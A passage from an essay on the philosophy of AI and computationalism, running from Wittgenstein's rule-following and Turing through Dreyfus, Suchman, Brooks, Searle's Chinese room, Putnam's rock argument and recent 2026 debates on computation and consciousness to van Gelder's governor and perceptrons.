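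A teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding 2 could give him another rule that explains how to apply the first, but he could misunderstand that one as well. If people had to interpret every rule before applying it, and an interpretation were just another rule, nobody could ever begin. Yet people add 2 without difficulty. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule "which is not an interpretation", and that people show this grasp by what they do. Training depends on reactions that people already share, such as looking where a finger points and not back along the arm.

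Wittgenstein distinguished following a rule from thinking that one is following it. Otherwise, whatever seemed right to a person would be right. He thought the difference between a right step and a wrong one depends on an established way of using the rule. Philosophers still dispute whether such a practice requires a community. Norman Malcolm thought it does, while Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought a person alone on an island could have one.

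Computationalists can reply that a computer applies its rules without interpreting them. When Turing's adding machine scans a 1 in the state Carry, it writes a 0 because of how it is built, so the regress stops at the hardware. *Wittgenstein And Computationalism* describes a similar reply by Fodor. He held that people learn a language using an inner language they already have, and critics objected that learning the inner language would require yet another one. Fodor answered that nobody learns the inner language, because it is innate and works like a computer program.

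This stops the regress, but it replaces following a rule with behaving in a certain way because of how one is built. Wittgenstein thought these were different. He pointed out that a drawing of a machine seems to fix how the parts must move, but real parts can bend, break or melt. A worn adding machine that gives 13 for 7 + 5 obeys the laws of physics as strictly as a new one, and people call 13 a mistake only because they use the machine for addition.

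### Turing in Wittgenstein's class

In notes he dictated to students in 1933–34, Wittgenstein remarked that the sentence "A machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as if one had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. Liu (2021), in *Wittgenstein in the Machine*, draws attention to his parody, the question of whether a machine can have toothache. Wittgenstein doubted that asking whether a machine can think had a clear sense, and was not predicting what engineers could build.

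Turing attended Wittgenstein's lectures on the foundations of mathematics in 1939, and the students' notes record their arguments. Wittgenstein asked him how many numerals he had learned to write down, and Turing answered ℵ₀, the number of whole numbers. Wittgenstein accepted the answer, but said it meant that Turing had learned a technique that sets no limit on the numerals he could write, not that he had learned an enormous number of them. Livingston, in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the 'Finitude' of Language*, sees the same problem of how finite signs can capture an infinite procedure in Turing's 1936 proof.

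Wittgenstein and Turing disagreed sharply about contradictions. Wittgenstein could not see why logicians feared a contradiction that nobody had found. If someone used the paradox of the liar to derive 2 × 2 = 369, he said, we should not call that multiplication. Turing replied that nobody can apply a calculus with confidence without knowing that it contains no hidden contradiction, because a bridge might fall down. Wittgenstein answered that only two things can go wrong, the bridge breaking or somebody miscalculating. He thought Turing was imagining a third, a fault in the calculus itself. Turing seems to have had the stronger argument, since an engineer who made no mistakes could derive any load from an inconsistent calculus.

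In a 1947 manuscript, Wittgenstein wrote that Turing's machines are "humans who calculate". Shanker (1987), in *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the nature of Church's thesis*, takes this as a criticism. On his reading, Turing's mathematics was sound but did not support the philosophical conclusions he drew from it. Turing's clerk works "mechanically" only in the sense of not stopping to think. She can still make a mistake, notice it, and point to the rule as her reason for correcting it. A machine's states correspond to her rules because someone designed them to, so the machine stands in for a person who follows rules but does not follow them itself.

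One of Wittgenstein's examples supports this. He imagines that a calculating machine came into existence by accident and that an animal walked over its keys, entering 25 × 20. The machine would display 500, but it is hard to believe that anyone or anything had done a sum.

Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, rejects the usual picture of Wittgenstein and Turing as enemies, which she finds in Ray Monk's biography of Wittgenstein. She argues that Turing's 1936 argument needs no theory of the mind, since he replaced the clerk's state of mind with a note of instructions that another person could pick up. Wittgenstein had already described people trained to use tables of rules in *The Brown Book*, which he dictated to students in 1934–35, and Floyd thinks this is the most likely inspiration for Turing's tables. In the summer of 1937 the two discussed such questions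 with their friend Alister Watson. Wittgenstein then drafted his remarks about the machine whose parts seem unable to bend. Floyd reads them as a tribute to Turing for tracing logic back to what people do with signs, and as a warning to readers who would treat the machine as more basic than the people.

Some of Floyd's best evidence is from Turing's 1948 report, where he wrote that an isolated man "does not develop any intellectual power" and that the human community as a whole carries out the search for new techniques. She is persuasive about the 1936 paper, though her case that *The Brown Book* influenced it is circumstantial. But Turing also conjectured that the cortex is something like a universal machine, and there Shanker's picture of a deep disagreement is more accurate.

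Some early AI researchers considered Wittgenstein an ally. Margaret Masterman, one of the students to whom he dictated his notes in 1933–34, founded the Cambridge Language Research Unit, which worked on machine translation in the 1950s. She rejected Chomsky's approach because he had modelled his rules of grammar on logic. Instead she had a computer work with a thesaurus, in which the meaning of a word depends on its connections with others. Liu uses this history to question the assumption that Wittgenstein's philosophy must be hostile to AI. Programmers certainly got useful ideas about language from it, but one can give a computer information about how people use words without believing that the computer itself uses words.

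### Alchemy

Hubert Dreyfus, who was teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew on Wittgenstein and on two philosophers of everyday experience, Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate Newell and Simon's work. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

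In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus reported that in 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves. He found that problem solving and translation had also stagnated after early successes, while pattern recognition had no easy early successes.

Dreyfus took his explanation from one of Simon's protocols. A chess player begins, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook", and then works through possible moves. Dreyfus called the second stage "counting out" and granted that a computer can do it. But the player "zeroed in" on the rook without checking each piece, guided by things on the fringe of his consciousness, much as people become aware of a ticking clock when it stops. Simon could reply that the player had searched the whole board unconsciously, but Dreyfus asked why the player would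 then switch from a fast, accurate search to a slow and awkward one.

Newell and Simon later gave a fairly good answer, that a chess master recognises thousands of familiar patterns and searches only from there. But this implies that noticing is not the kind of search their early programs performed.

Dreyfus also discussed the engineering student who, unlike GPS, had gone back to correct an earlier step. Newell and Simon proposed giving GPS some hindsight, which Dreyfus compared to astronomers adding epicycles to save Ptolemy's system. He thought the student had grasped what was essential in the problem, and that no program could do this by trial and error. He counted this as a distinctively human ability, along with fringe consciousness and the tolerance of ambiguity. He concluded that digital computers would do well at logic and draughts, make limited progress in chess, and fail at everyday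 language.

### Four assumptions

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the last edition of a book he first published in 1972, Dreyfus (1992) attributes researchers' continued optimism to four assumptions and rejects each of them.

The biological assumption is that the brain works with something like on/off switches, as in McCulloch and Pitts's theory. Dreyfus accepts that a nerve impulse either happens or does not, but argues that the brain would be digital only if each impulse stood for a symbol. If the rate of firing carries the information, as von Neumann suspected, the brain works as an analogue device. Even a digital brain might be a randomly connected network that contains nothing like a heuristic program. The physiological evidence supported Dreyfus, as the frog's bug perceivers had already suggested.

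The psychological assumption is that the mind processes information by following formal rules, whatever the brain is like. Dreyfus asks what rules someone could be following when she picks out a red square from a set of coloured shapes. One might tell her to count the sides, and even explain how to recognise a side, but it is hard to think of instructions for telling red from blue. Theorists then say that she does the rest unconsciously. Dreyfus also accuses Newell and Simon of circular reasoning, because they offered their programs as evidence for the assumption and relied on the same assumption to treat the programs' failures as temporary.

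Dreyfus calls the next assumption epistemological. It is weaker because it allows that people may not follow rules. It holds only that rules can describe any orderly behaviour, and that a computer can use those rules to reproduce it. A cyclist keeps her balance by winding along curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. She doesn't know or need this rule, but a designer might use it.

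Dreyfus doubted that anyone could do the same for conversation. A person talking about promising young authors might say "The idea is in the pen", and the others would understand, although an idea cannot literally be in a pen. One could write rules for breaking the rules, but speakers could break those too. This shows only that the task looks endless, so he added Wittgenstein's regress argument. A complete set of rules for using language would need rules for recognising when each rule applies, then rules for applying those, and so on. A computer can escape the regress only by starting from facts that need no interpretation.

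The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts. McCarthy had used a formula for being at home. Dreyfus replied that you can be at home while you are in the garden, and that you can stand inside a house you own without being at home, if you have not moved in yet. Bar-Hillel had used the sentence "The box was in the pen" to show that a translator has to know the sizes of toy boxes, playpens and fountain pens. Minsky thought a program could simply store such facts. But Dreyfus pointed out that if someone whispered the same sentence in a James Bond film, "pen" might well mean a fountain pen. He thought the situation determines which facts matter, and he did not believe that a situation is made of facts.

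These examples are very effective against axioms like McCarthy's but less effective against computers in general, because Dreyfus inferred too quickly that a machine that stores separate digits must represent the world as separate facts. A digital computer can also store millions of numbers, none of which stands for a fact by itself.

### Training wheels

Dreyfus admitted that he at first had no argument that skills are not hidden rules. He credited Stuart with supplying one, which they published together in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A beginner at chess applies rules to features that anyone can identify, such as which side has more pieces. With experience she starts to see things that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side. A competent player chooses a goal and looks at the board with it in mind. A proficient player immediately sees what matters but still has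 to decide what to do, while an expert immediately sees which move to make as well.

Edward Feigenbaum argued that people who learned to tie their shoelaces by a rule must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to claiming that cyclists who learned with training wheels now ride on invisible ones. He is right that learning by a rule is no evidence of using it afterwards. But the fact that experts don't notice themselves following rules is not good evidence that they use none, because people are unaware of most of what their brains do.

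Critics also asked how else the brain could produce skilled behaviour. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus first suggested that it might store something like holograms of past situations, an idea that Hubert later called vague and implausible. By 1992 he had a better candidate in neural networks, which learn from examples what response goes with each situation, without being given rules about the features of either. The brothers described networks and symbol systems as rival schools, and called the symbolic school the heir to the "rationalist, reductionist tradition in philosophy".

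### The machine beats Dreyfus

Paul Armer, who had hired Dreyfus at RAND, had expected an impartial critic. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he delayed the 1965 paper but decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it. It became one of RAND's best sellers. Newell and Simon criticised it vigorously. Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky, wrote a long reply in 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. One chapter, "Liars?", is about what Dreyfus had accused Simon of hiding. Dreyfus later recalled that AI researchers at his own university did not dare to be seen having lunch with him.

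In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at Dreyfus's university. A newsletter for AI researchers reported the game under a headline to the effect that a ten-year-old could beat the machine, but the machine could beat Dreyfus. He protested that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never predicted that they would not improve. This is partly true, since his remark that no program could play even amateur chess was about the programs that existed when he wrote it. But he had also written that the limits of a heuristic chess program would turn out to be "a matter of principle", and Mac Hack was a heuristic program.

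Simon's prediction failed too, since the world champion did not lose a match to a computer until 1997.

### Plans and photocopiers

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman brought better evidence to the debate by watching people at work. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of first-time users making copies on a large photocopier at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. The machine's help system was designed around an assumed plan for each copying job and displayed instructions one step at a time. Suchman used pairs because people who share a task tell each other what they think is going on.

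She transcribed the films in four columns. Two recorded the users' actions, one for those the machine could detect, such as pressing a button, and one for those it could not, including everything they said. The other two recorded what the machine displayed and the designers' reasons for displaying it. Read together, the columns show where the users misread the machine and where it failed to detect their mistakes. To copy from a bound book, for example, the user first had to make one loose copy to feed through the machine later. People who expected a finished set could take the single copy for a fault. At other times the machine registered a mistake as the correct action, so it displayed the next instruction and the users went further wrong. A human helper would have overheard them and stepped in.

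Suchman argued against the idea, which she found in Miller, Galanter and Pribram and in Newell and Simon, that a plan controls what a person does as a program controls a computer. In her example, someone about to canoe through rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then steer hard to the right. Once in the water, she responds to the current with her skills. The plan helps her reach a good position for using those skills, but it does not contain them.

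Suchman's films show convincingly that the photocopier had far too little access to what its users were doing. They are weaker evidence about human action in general, because anyone's plans are likely to go wrong with an unfamiliar machine. In 1993 Simon and Alonso Vera answered that a symbol system can also revise its plans as the situation changes. Many planning programs do this, so the idea of an inner program survives. But Suchman did undermine the idea that one can explain an action by stating the plan behind it.

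### A convert from AI

In 1986 Terry Winograd, an AI researcher, joined the critics with *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, written with Fernando Flores, a former finance minister of Chile. Winograd had written SHRDLU, a program of about 1970 that carried out typed English instructions in a simulated world of coloured blocks and was one of the most admired achievements in the field. In one of the book's examples, someone asks if there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the aubergine. The answer is true if "water" means the substance anywhere inside the refrigerator, but it is useless to someone who is thirsty. Winograd and Flores argue that what counts as water depends on what the speakers are doing, and that a program can only work with the distinctions its designer chose in advance.

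They took from Heidegger the idea that people do not normally represent their tools to themselves. A carpenter at work does not think about the hammer until it breaks or slips. They also drew on the biologist Humberto Maturana, who had helped study the frog's eye and had come to deny that the nervous system works by building representations of the world.

In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Winograd and Flores concluded that designers should stop trying to make computers understand language and instead use them to help people deal with each other. Although they had stressed in the book how much a designer's categories leave out, Flores's company sold a program called the Coordinator, in which users labelled their messages as requests, promises and so on. Suchman later objected that such labels impose a discipline on workers that ordinary conversation does not.

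### Robots without a map

The Australian roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar position by building machines. Earlier robots had used their sensors to make a model of the room, planned a route through the model and then moved, which was slow and went wrong when anything changed. Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built robots out of layers, each connecting sensors to movement directly. One of the first, called Allen, had three:

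1. Move away from anything close, and stop if something is straight ahead.
2. Choose a random direction every ten seconds or so and go that way.
3. Look for a distant place and head towards it, overriding the second layer.

The lower layers keep working when Brooks adds a higher one, so a robot trying to reach the far end of a room still avoids people who walk in front of it. No part of the robot has a map of the room. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from desks. Its hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between the fingers, and the arm only had to put the fingers on either side of a can. The hand received no signal that the arm had found one. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks summed up his approach as using the world as its own model.

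Brooks noted the resemblance to work inspired by Heidegger but said his own reasons were purely engineering ones. His robots are good evidence that some useful behaviour needs no central plan. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, responded by asking how far this would go, since a robot can avoid a chair by reacting to it but cannot react to something absent, such as next week's appointment. Each layer of Brooks's robots was a set of finite automata, the machines with a fixed number of states that Kleene had studied. The robots are therefore evidence against the classical view but not against computationalism.

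### What better machines leave open

A defender of computationalism can accept much of this. Skill may be computation without explicit rules, as when a network learns to recognise faces without storing any statement about noses. Dreyfus's own 1992 account of how the brain might produce skilled behaviour is of this type, since it relies on a network that an ordinary computer can run.

Better machines have also removed much of the evidence Dreyfus began with. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of lecture slides on his 1965 paper, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks outperform people in three of the areas where Dreyfus had found stagnation: games, translation and pattern recognition. The exception was problem solving, and it hardly holds any longer. Dreyfus could reply that these systems do not work by the methods he attacked. But they run on digital computers, and in 1965 he had written that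 the machines to do such things "could not be digital computers".

Dreyfus's argument about expertise concerns people, so it does not depend on how well programs perform. A program's victory over a chess master does not show whether she still uses the rules she learned as a beginner. Similarly, only studies of people could refute Suchman's account of plans.

Shanker's reading of Wittgenstein is also untouched, since he would say of a perfect calculating machine what he said of Turing's. The weak point of this reading is that it seems to depend on how people treat machines. People correct a child who is counting in twos and writes 1,004 after 1,000, and they expect her in time to correct herself and others. Turing wanted to educate a machine in much this way. If a machine ever took part fully in the practice, accepting corrections and giving reasons for its own, Wittgenstein's account would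 give no obvious ground for denying that it followed rules. The denial would have to rest on something else about the machine, for example that it feels nothing or means nothing by its words.

Computationalists can also argue that an account of the brain might explain how a trained person comes to write 1,002 after 1,000, while an account of the practice of counting explains why 1,002 is correct. Wittgenstein's argument allows this, because he never denied that something in the brain makes the training possible. But on this view the person follows the rule, while the brain mechanism obeys only what Turing called laws of behaviour.

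## Meaning, and whether a brain computes at all

Even if a machine accepted corrections, gave reasons for what it does and talked as sensibly as any person, someone could still hold that it means nothing by its words. The American philosopher John Searle defended this position with an argument that applies however well the machine performs, so better programs cannot refute it. He and Putnam later raised a more basic doubt about whether any fact determines which program a machine, or a brain, is running.

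### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) took its example from a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. If a man in a story was served a burned hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could infer that he didn't eat it, though this isn't stated in the story. Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand it. He had no objection to using computers as tools for testing theories of the mind.

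He then imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script (Schank's word for stored knowledge about a situation such as eating in a restaurant), the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. He gets so good at this that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything the computer does without understanding any Chinese.

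Searle later restated the argument in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a "derivation from axioms". In plain words, it is:

1. Programs are formal, which means that they deal with symbols only by their shape.
2. Minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough to give anything a mind.

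The dispute is mostly about premise 3, which the room is supposed to support. Researchers at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a system that includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders of the reply say he would then contain two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objected that the English one knows the story is about hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle".

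This answer assumes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him does. But parts of people often do things that the whole person can't. Your visual system works out how far away things are from small differences between the images in your two eyes, and you probably couldn't do the calculation if someone gave you the images on paper. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) gives a reason to expect a second mind. The man's brain has one causal structure and the changing marks on paper have another, much as one computer can run two programs at once. If minds arise from causal structure, there should be two of them here. Searle denies that minds arise this way. The systems reply therefore shows that his example doesn't prove premise 3, but it doesn't show that the room understands anything.

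Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle pointed out that this concedes that thinking is more than handling symbols. He also thought it wouldn't help, because if he were inside the robot, some of his Chinese symbols would come from the camera and others would move the legs, but he wouldn't know that and would still only be matching shapes. Here again he looks for the understanding in the man. If a symbol stands for whales because whales cause it to appear, as Fodor roughly thought, the man's ignorance of the connection doesn't show that there isn't one. But anyone who defends the robot this way has given up the claim that a program alone is enough for understanding.

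A third group proposed a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because they copy the pattern of the brain's activity without its power to produce understanding. He allowed that Martians made of different stuff might have this power, and said that whether they do is an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll can carry out photosynthesis. It is hard to see how anyone could answer it, because his own reasons for thinking that dogs have minds, that they behave sensibly and are made of the same sort of stuff as people, give no guidance about Martians.

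Even if premise 3 is true, the conclusion may not follow, because a program is a text and running it is a physical process. Chalmers parodied the argument in a 1996 book. Recipes are formal, cakes are crumbly, and form is not enough for crumbliness, but you can still make a cake by following a recipe. Searle had already answered that a program's only causal power is to produce its next step when it runs. How significant that power is depends on what running a program involves.

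### Does a rock run programs?

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton. Chalmers sets out the proof in detail. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that only alternates between two states, A and B. Light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same total state twice. Let s1 stand for all the states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 for those in the second, and so on.

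| Minute starting at | State of the rock | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B |
| 12:02 | s3 | A |
| 12:03 | s4 | B |
| 12:04 | s5 | A |
| 12:05 | s6 | B |
| 12:06 | s7 | A |

We can now define the physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and b as "s2 or s4 or s6". The rock then alternates between a and b, just as the automaton alternates between A and B. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, however many states it has. So if having a mind is just running the right automaton, a rock has a mind.

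Putnam agreed that a rock can't run an automaton that has to take in questions and give answers. But he argued that anything with the right inputs and outputs runs every automaton with those inputs and outputs. Functionalism would then amount to behaviourism, which Putnam had meant it to replace.

Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 with much less detail. He claimed that under some interpretation the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word-processing program. On this view, whether a wall or a brain computes depends on how an observer chooses to describe it, so scientists could not discover computation in it as they might discover its mass. This goes further than his Chinese room argument of 1980, in which he accepted that people run any number of programs and denied only that this is why they understand anything.

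Chalmers replied that running a program takes more than passing through the right states once. If the program has a rule that A leads to B, then whenever the object is in a state that stands for A, it must go into one that stands for B, however it got there. The rock fails this test, because a slight change in the weather could have put it into a state that Putnam's mapping doesn't cover. The object must also satisfy the rules for transitions it never makes. If the automaton's table has a rule that C leads to D, the rock must have a state that stands for C and would lead to one that stands for D, even if the automaton never enters C during the run. Putnam's mapping doesn't connect C to anything. Turing's machine for adding one, for example, needs eight steps to turn 1011 into 1100. One can match eight states of a rock to those steps, but nothing about the rock ensures that it would have turned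 111 into 1000.

Chalmers admits that a rock containing a clock and a dial passes this test for automata without inputs. The clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of states, and the dial is any part that stays as it is set, such as a scratch. Different dial settings can supply the states that didn't come up. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since they can only follow a fixed path. Adding inputs makes the test harder, but something that records its inputs can still pass too easily. A device that always outputs 0, with a recorder and a dial attached, counts as running a program that works out whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the answer.

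Chalmers's solution is to describe a program's state as a list of separate parts, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape, and to require a separate physical region for each. The parts must affect one another as the program specifies, for every combination of their states. A fake can pass only if each part keeps a record of all the others. With three parts, it would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps. No real wall or rock is like that. He thinks that even a fake that large shouldn't count, but leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

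The British computer scientist Mark Bishop accepted that a rock may not run the whole program, but argued that this doesn't matter. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends the weaker claim that over a limited time every such object goes through the same sequence of states as the program. The American philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised a related worry in 1989. Disabling an idle part of a conscious machine changes what the machine would have done in other circumstances, but it is odd to think that this could change what the machine is feeling now.

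That is a real problem for the view that consciousness is computation, but much less of one for the view that cognition is. Being able to add depends partly on what you would have answered if the numbers had been different, so reciting one correct sum from memory doesn't show that ability. Chalmers's reply to Putnam therefore works better for arithmetic than for pain.

### What makes something a computer

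In *Physical Computation* (2015), Piccinini tried to distinguish computers from other things without referring to an observer. On his account, something computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to turn inputs into outputs by a rule that depends only on differences between parts of the inputs, and not on what they are made of. A rock has no function, so it doesn't compute. A stomach has one, but its function is to break down food, and it matters what the food is made of. Searle had complained that the systems reply would make his stomach a mind, since one can describe it as processing information, but on Piccinini's account the stomach doesn't compute. An adding circuit does, because relays, transistors or beads could do the same job.

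Whether the brain computes is therefore an empirical question. The evidence that it does is fairly good, since the eye, the ear and the skin all send the brain the same kind of impulses, and what matters seems to be their rate and timing. In 2013 Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argued that these signals are neither strings of digits nor the smoothly varying quantities of an analogue computer, so the brain computes in its own way. If they are right, computationalism is true, but the classical view faces a serious objection because it requires strings of symbols.

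### Mapmakers

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that the mechanistic account still depends on a hidden observer. He accepts that a transistor settles at a stable voltage without anyone's help, but thinks only a person can treat 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts as the same symbol, "1". To do so, the person needs concepts to assign to the voltages, and those concepts come from experience. Lerchner concludes that computation depends on a conscious "mapmaker" and so cannot produce consciousness. The abstraction fallacy is the mistake of treating a description of a physical process as if it were the process.

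Lerchner's main example against Piccinini is a device that steps through a series of voltages. The series could stand for a melody, the same melody backwards, or stock prices, and nothing in the device determines which. He argues that the device supplies the physical states, but a "mapmaker" must decide what they stand for.

The example shows that physics doesn't settle what the voltages stand for. Piccinini can agree, because he defines computation without mentioning what anything stands for. The remark about 2.0 and 2.1 volts is also weaker than it looks. An engineer chose to make the next gate in an ordinary digital circuit give the same output for both, but it now does so whether or not anyone is looking. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) gives Lerchner a more general reply, that an observer supplies the description of a system but doesn't create the causal organisation being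 described.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, side with Lerchner but point out that most of his case is old. They trace it to Alfred Korzybski's remark in 1933 that the map is not the territory, to Searle, and to Winograd and Flores, who described programs that drew circles on a screen although their designers had never thought about circles. They also take up an example that they published with Matthew Spencer and others in 2013, of a single logic gate:

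| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means "true" | If 0 V means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The gate computes "and" under one interpretation of its states and "or" under the other, and its physical properties don't determine which is correct. Shannon noticed the same thing about relays in 1938. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that evolution can't determine what a brain computes either, because it favours mechanisms that help an animal survive, however we label their states.

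They are right about the labels, but the choice is narrow. No labelling of the wires will turn this gate into "exclusive or", because one of the gate's four outputs differs from the other three, while "exclusive or" is true in two cases and false in two. A defender of the mechanistic account can say that the gate computes the pattern both readings share. Bishop and Nasuto themselves note that the number of consistent readings shrinks as a system becomes more complex.

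Bishop and Nasuto also object more broadly that if two different machines can carry out the same computation, then the computation is an abstract type, and someone has to decide which machines belong to it. But the same reasoning would apply to hearts and wings, which are types too, and an animal doesn't need anyone's decision to have a heart. The objection would also count against their own theory, that consciousness belongs to living things that maintain themselves through metabolism. They say that they identify each conscious state with a particular physical process, and not consciousness in general with one type. But they still have to say which processes qualify, and "metabolic self-maintenance" is a type.

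The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai put the opposing case in a slogan: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) propose a test for which states are the system's own. Suppose a machine stores two digits, x and y. At each step x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input is 1. A huge table listing the right output for every series of inputs would behave the same from outside. The test is to change x directly. The machine's later behaviour then changes as the rule requires, but the table fails because it has no x to change, and Putnam's rock fails for the same reason.

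Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends on such internal organisation, then any system with the same organisation has the same consciousness, even a computer simulation. They say the result follows almost immediately from their definitions. But it depends on the premise, which Searle, Lerchner, and Bishop and Nasuto deny. Bishop and Nasuto object that two systems could share all their causal organisation although only one has anything at stake in staying alive.

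These recent arguments are much more about consciousness than about cognition. Lerchner expects highly capable artificial general intelligence to be a tool that feels nothing, although he also denies that machines have real concepts. Bishop and Nasuto accept that the methods neural networks use may come close to those of human symbolic thinking. They claim that computation alone can't reproduce all of human intelligence, but they rely partly on speculative theories in which consciousness itself affects what the brain does. One could accept everything they say about experience and still hold that remembering a name or planning a journey is a computation. Searle's room is a more direct threat to computationalism because it is about understanding a story, which is a clear case of cognition.

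### The governor

In a 1995 paper, *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, the Australian philosopher Tim van Gelder challenged Fodor's claim that the computational theory was the only game in town. His example was a part of a steam engine. Eighteenth-century factories needed their engines to run at a constant speed, although the load and the steam pressure kept changing. A designer who thought like a programmer might solve the problem this way:

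1. Measure the speed of the engine.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to move the throttle valve.
4. Move the valve and start again.

James Watt's governor does none of this. The engine turns an upright spindle, from which two hinged arms with heavy balls on their ends hang down. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the valve. The engine then slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again. Van Gelder gives an equation for the angle θ between the arms and the spindle:

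d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here ω is the speed of the engine, n is a constant for the gears, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. When the arms are steady, the left side and the friction term are both zero, which leaves cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long, θ is about 60 degrees when the spindle turns 60 times a minute and about 69 degrees at 70 turns a minute.

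Van Gelder thought "represent" was too crude a word for how the angle of the arms relates to the speed. The angle matches the speed only when the arms are steady, and lags behind whenever the speed is changing. The arms and the speed also alter each other at the same time. The equations explain how the governor works without describing the angle as a representation. He proposed that cognition might be similar, with the brain, the body and their surroundings continuously affecting one another. He pointed to models of decision-making by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, in which a person's preference drifts between the options until it is strong enough for the person to choose.

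The American philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve has to respond to the speed and is connected to it only through the arms. On this view one can describe the governor as a simple analogue computer that works out a valve setting from a speed. Van Gelder could answer that if a description were enough, Putnam's rock would be a computer too. By Piccinini's test, it is reasonable to say that this part of the governor computes, because an electrical signal could replace the arms and do the same job, whereas the engine needs actual steam. But it computes without symbols, separate steps or stored rules, so it does not support the classical view.

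Kirsh's objection to Brooks's robots also applies to the governor, because the speed it regulates is always there to act on it. In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that people need something inside them to stand for things that are absent. Van Gelder's equations could describe a brain that does this, but that brain would have representations.

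## Neural networks as a rival account of reasoning

Van Gelder wanted to explain thinking without computation. Connectionists departed less from the classical view but weakened it more. They agreed that the brain computes, but held that cognition arises in networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned. On this view, a person can reason well without rules of logic in her head or inner sentences for those rules to work on.

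### Perceptrons

McCulloch and Pitts chose every connection in their nets by hand. In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a network that adjusted some of its connections itself. Each connection has a weight, which can be negative, and the output unit fires if the weights of its active inputs add up to at least a threshold. After a mistake, the perceptron raises the weights of the active inputs if the unit should have fired, and lowers them if it shouldn't have. If some set of weights gets every training example right, this procedure will find such a set after finitely many corrections.

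A single McCulloch–Pitts unit can't compute many logical functions, even with adjustable weights. It can't compute "exclusive or", for example, because if each input alone is enough to reach the threshold, the two together are more than enough, and the unit fires when it shouldn't.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved stronger results about machines with a first layer of fixed detectors, each covering part of a picture. For example, no such machine can tell whether the number of black dots is odd unless a single detector covers every dot. A second layer of adjustable weights overcomes limits like these, but nobody had a good way to train one, and Minsky and Papert suspected that adding it would be "sterile".

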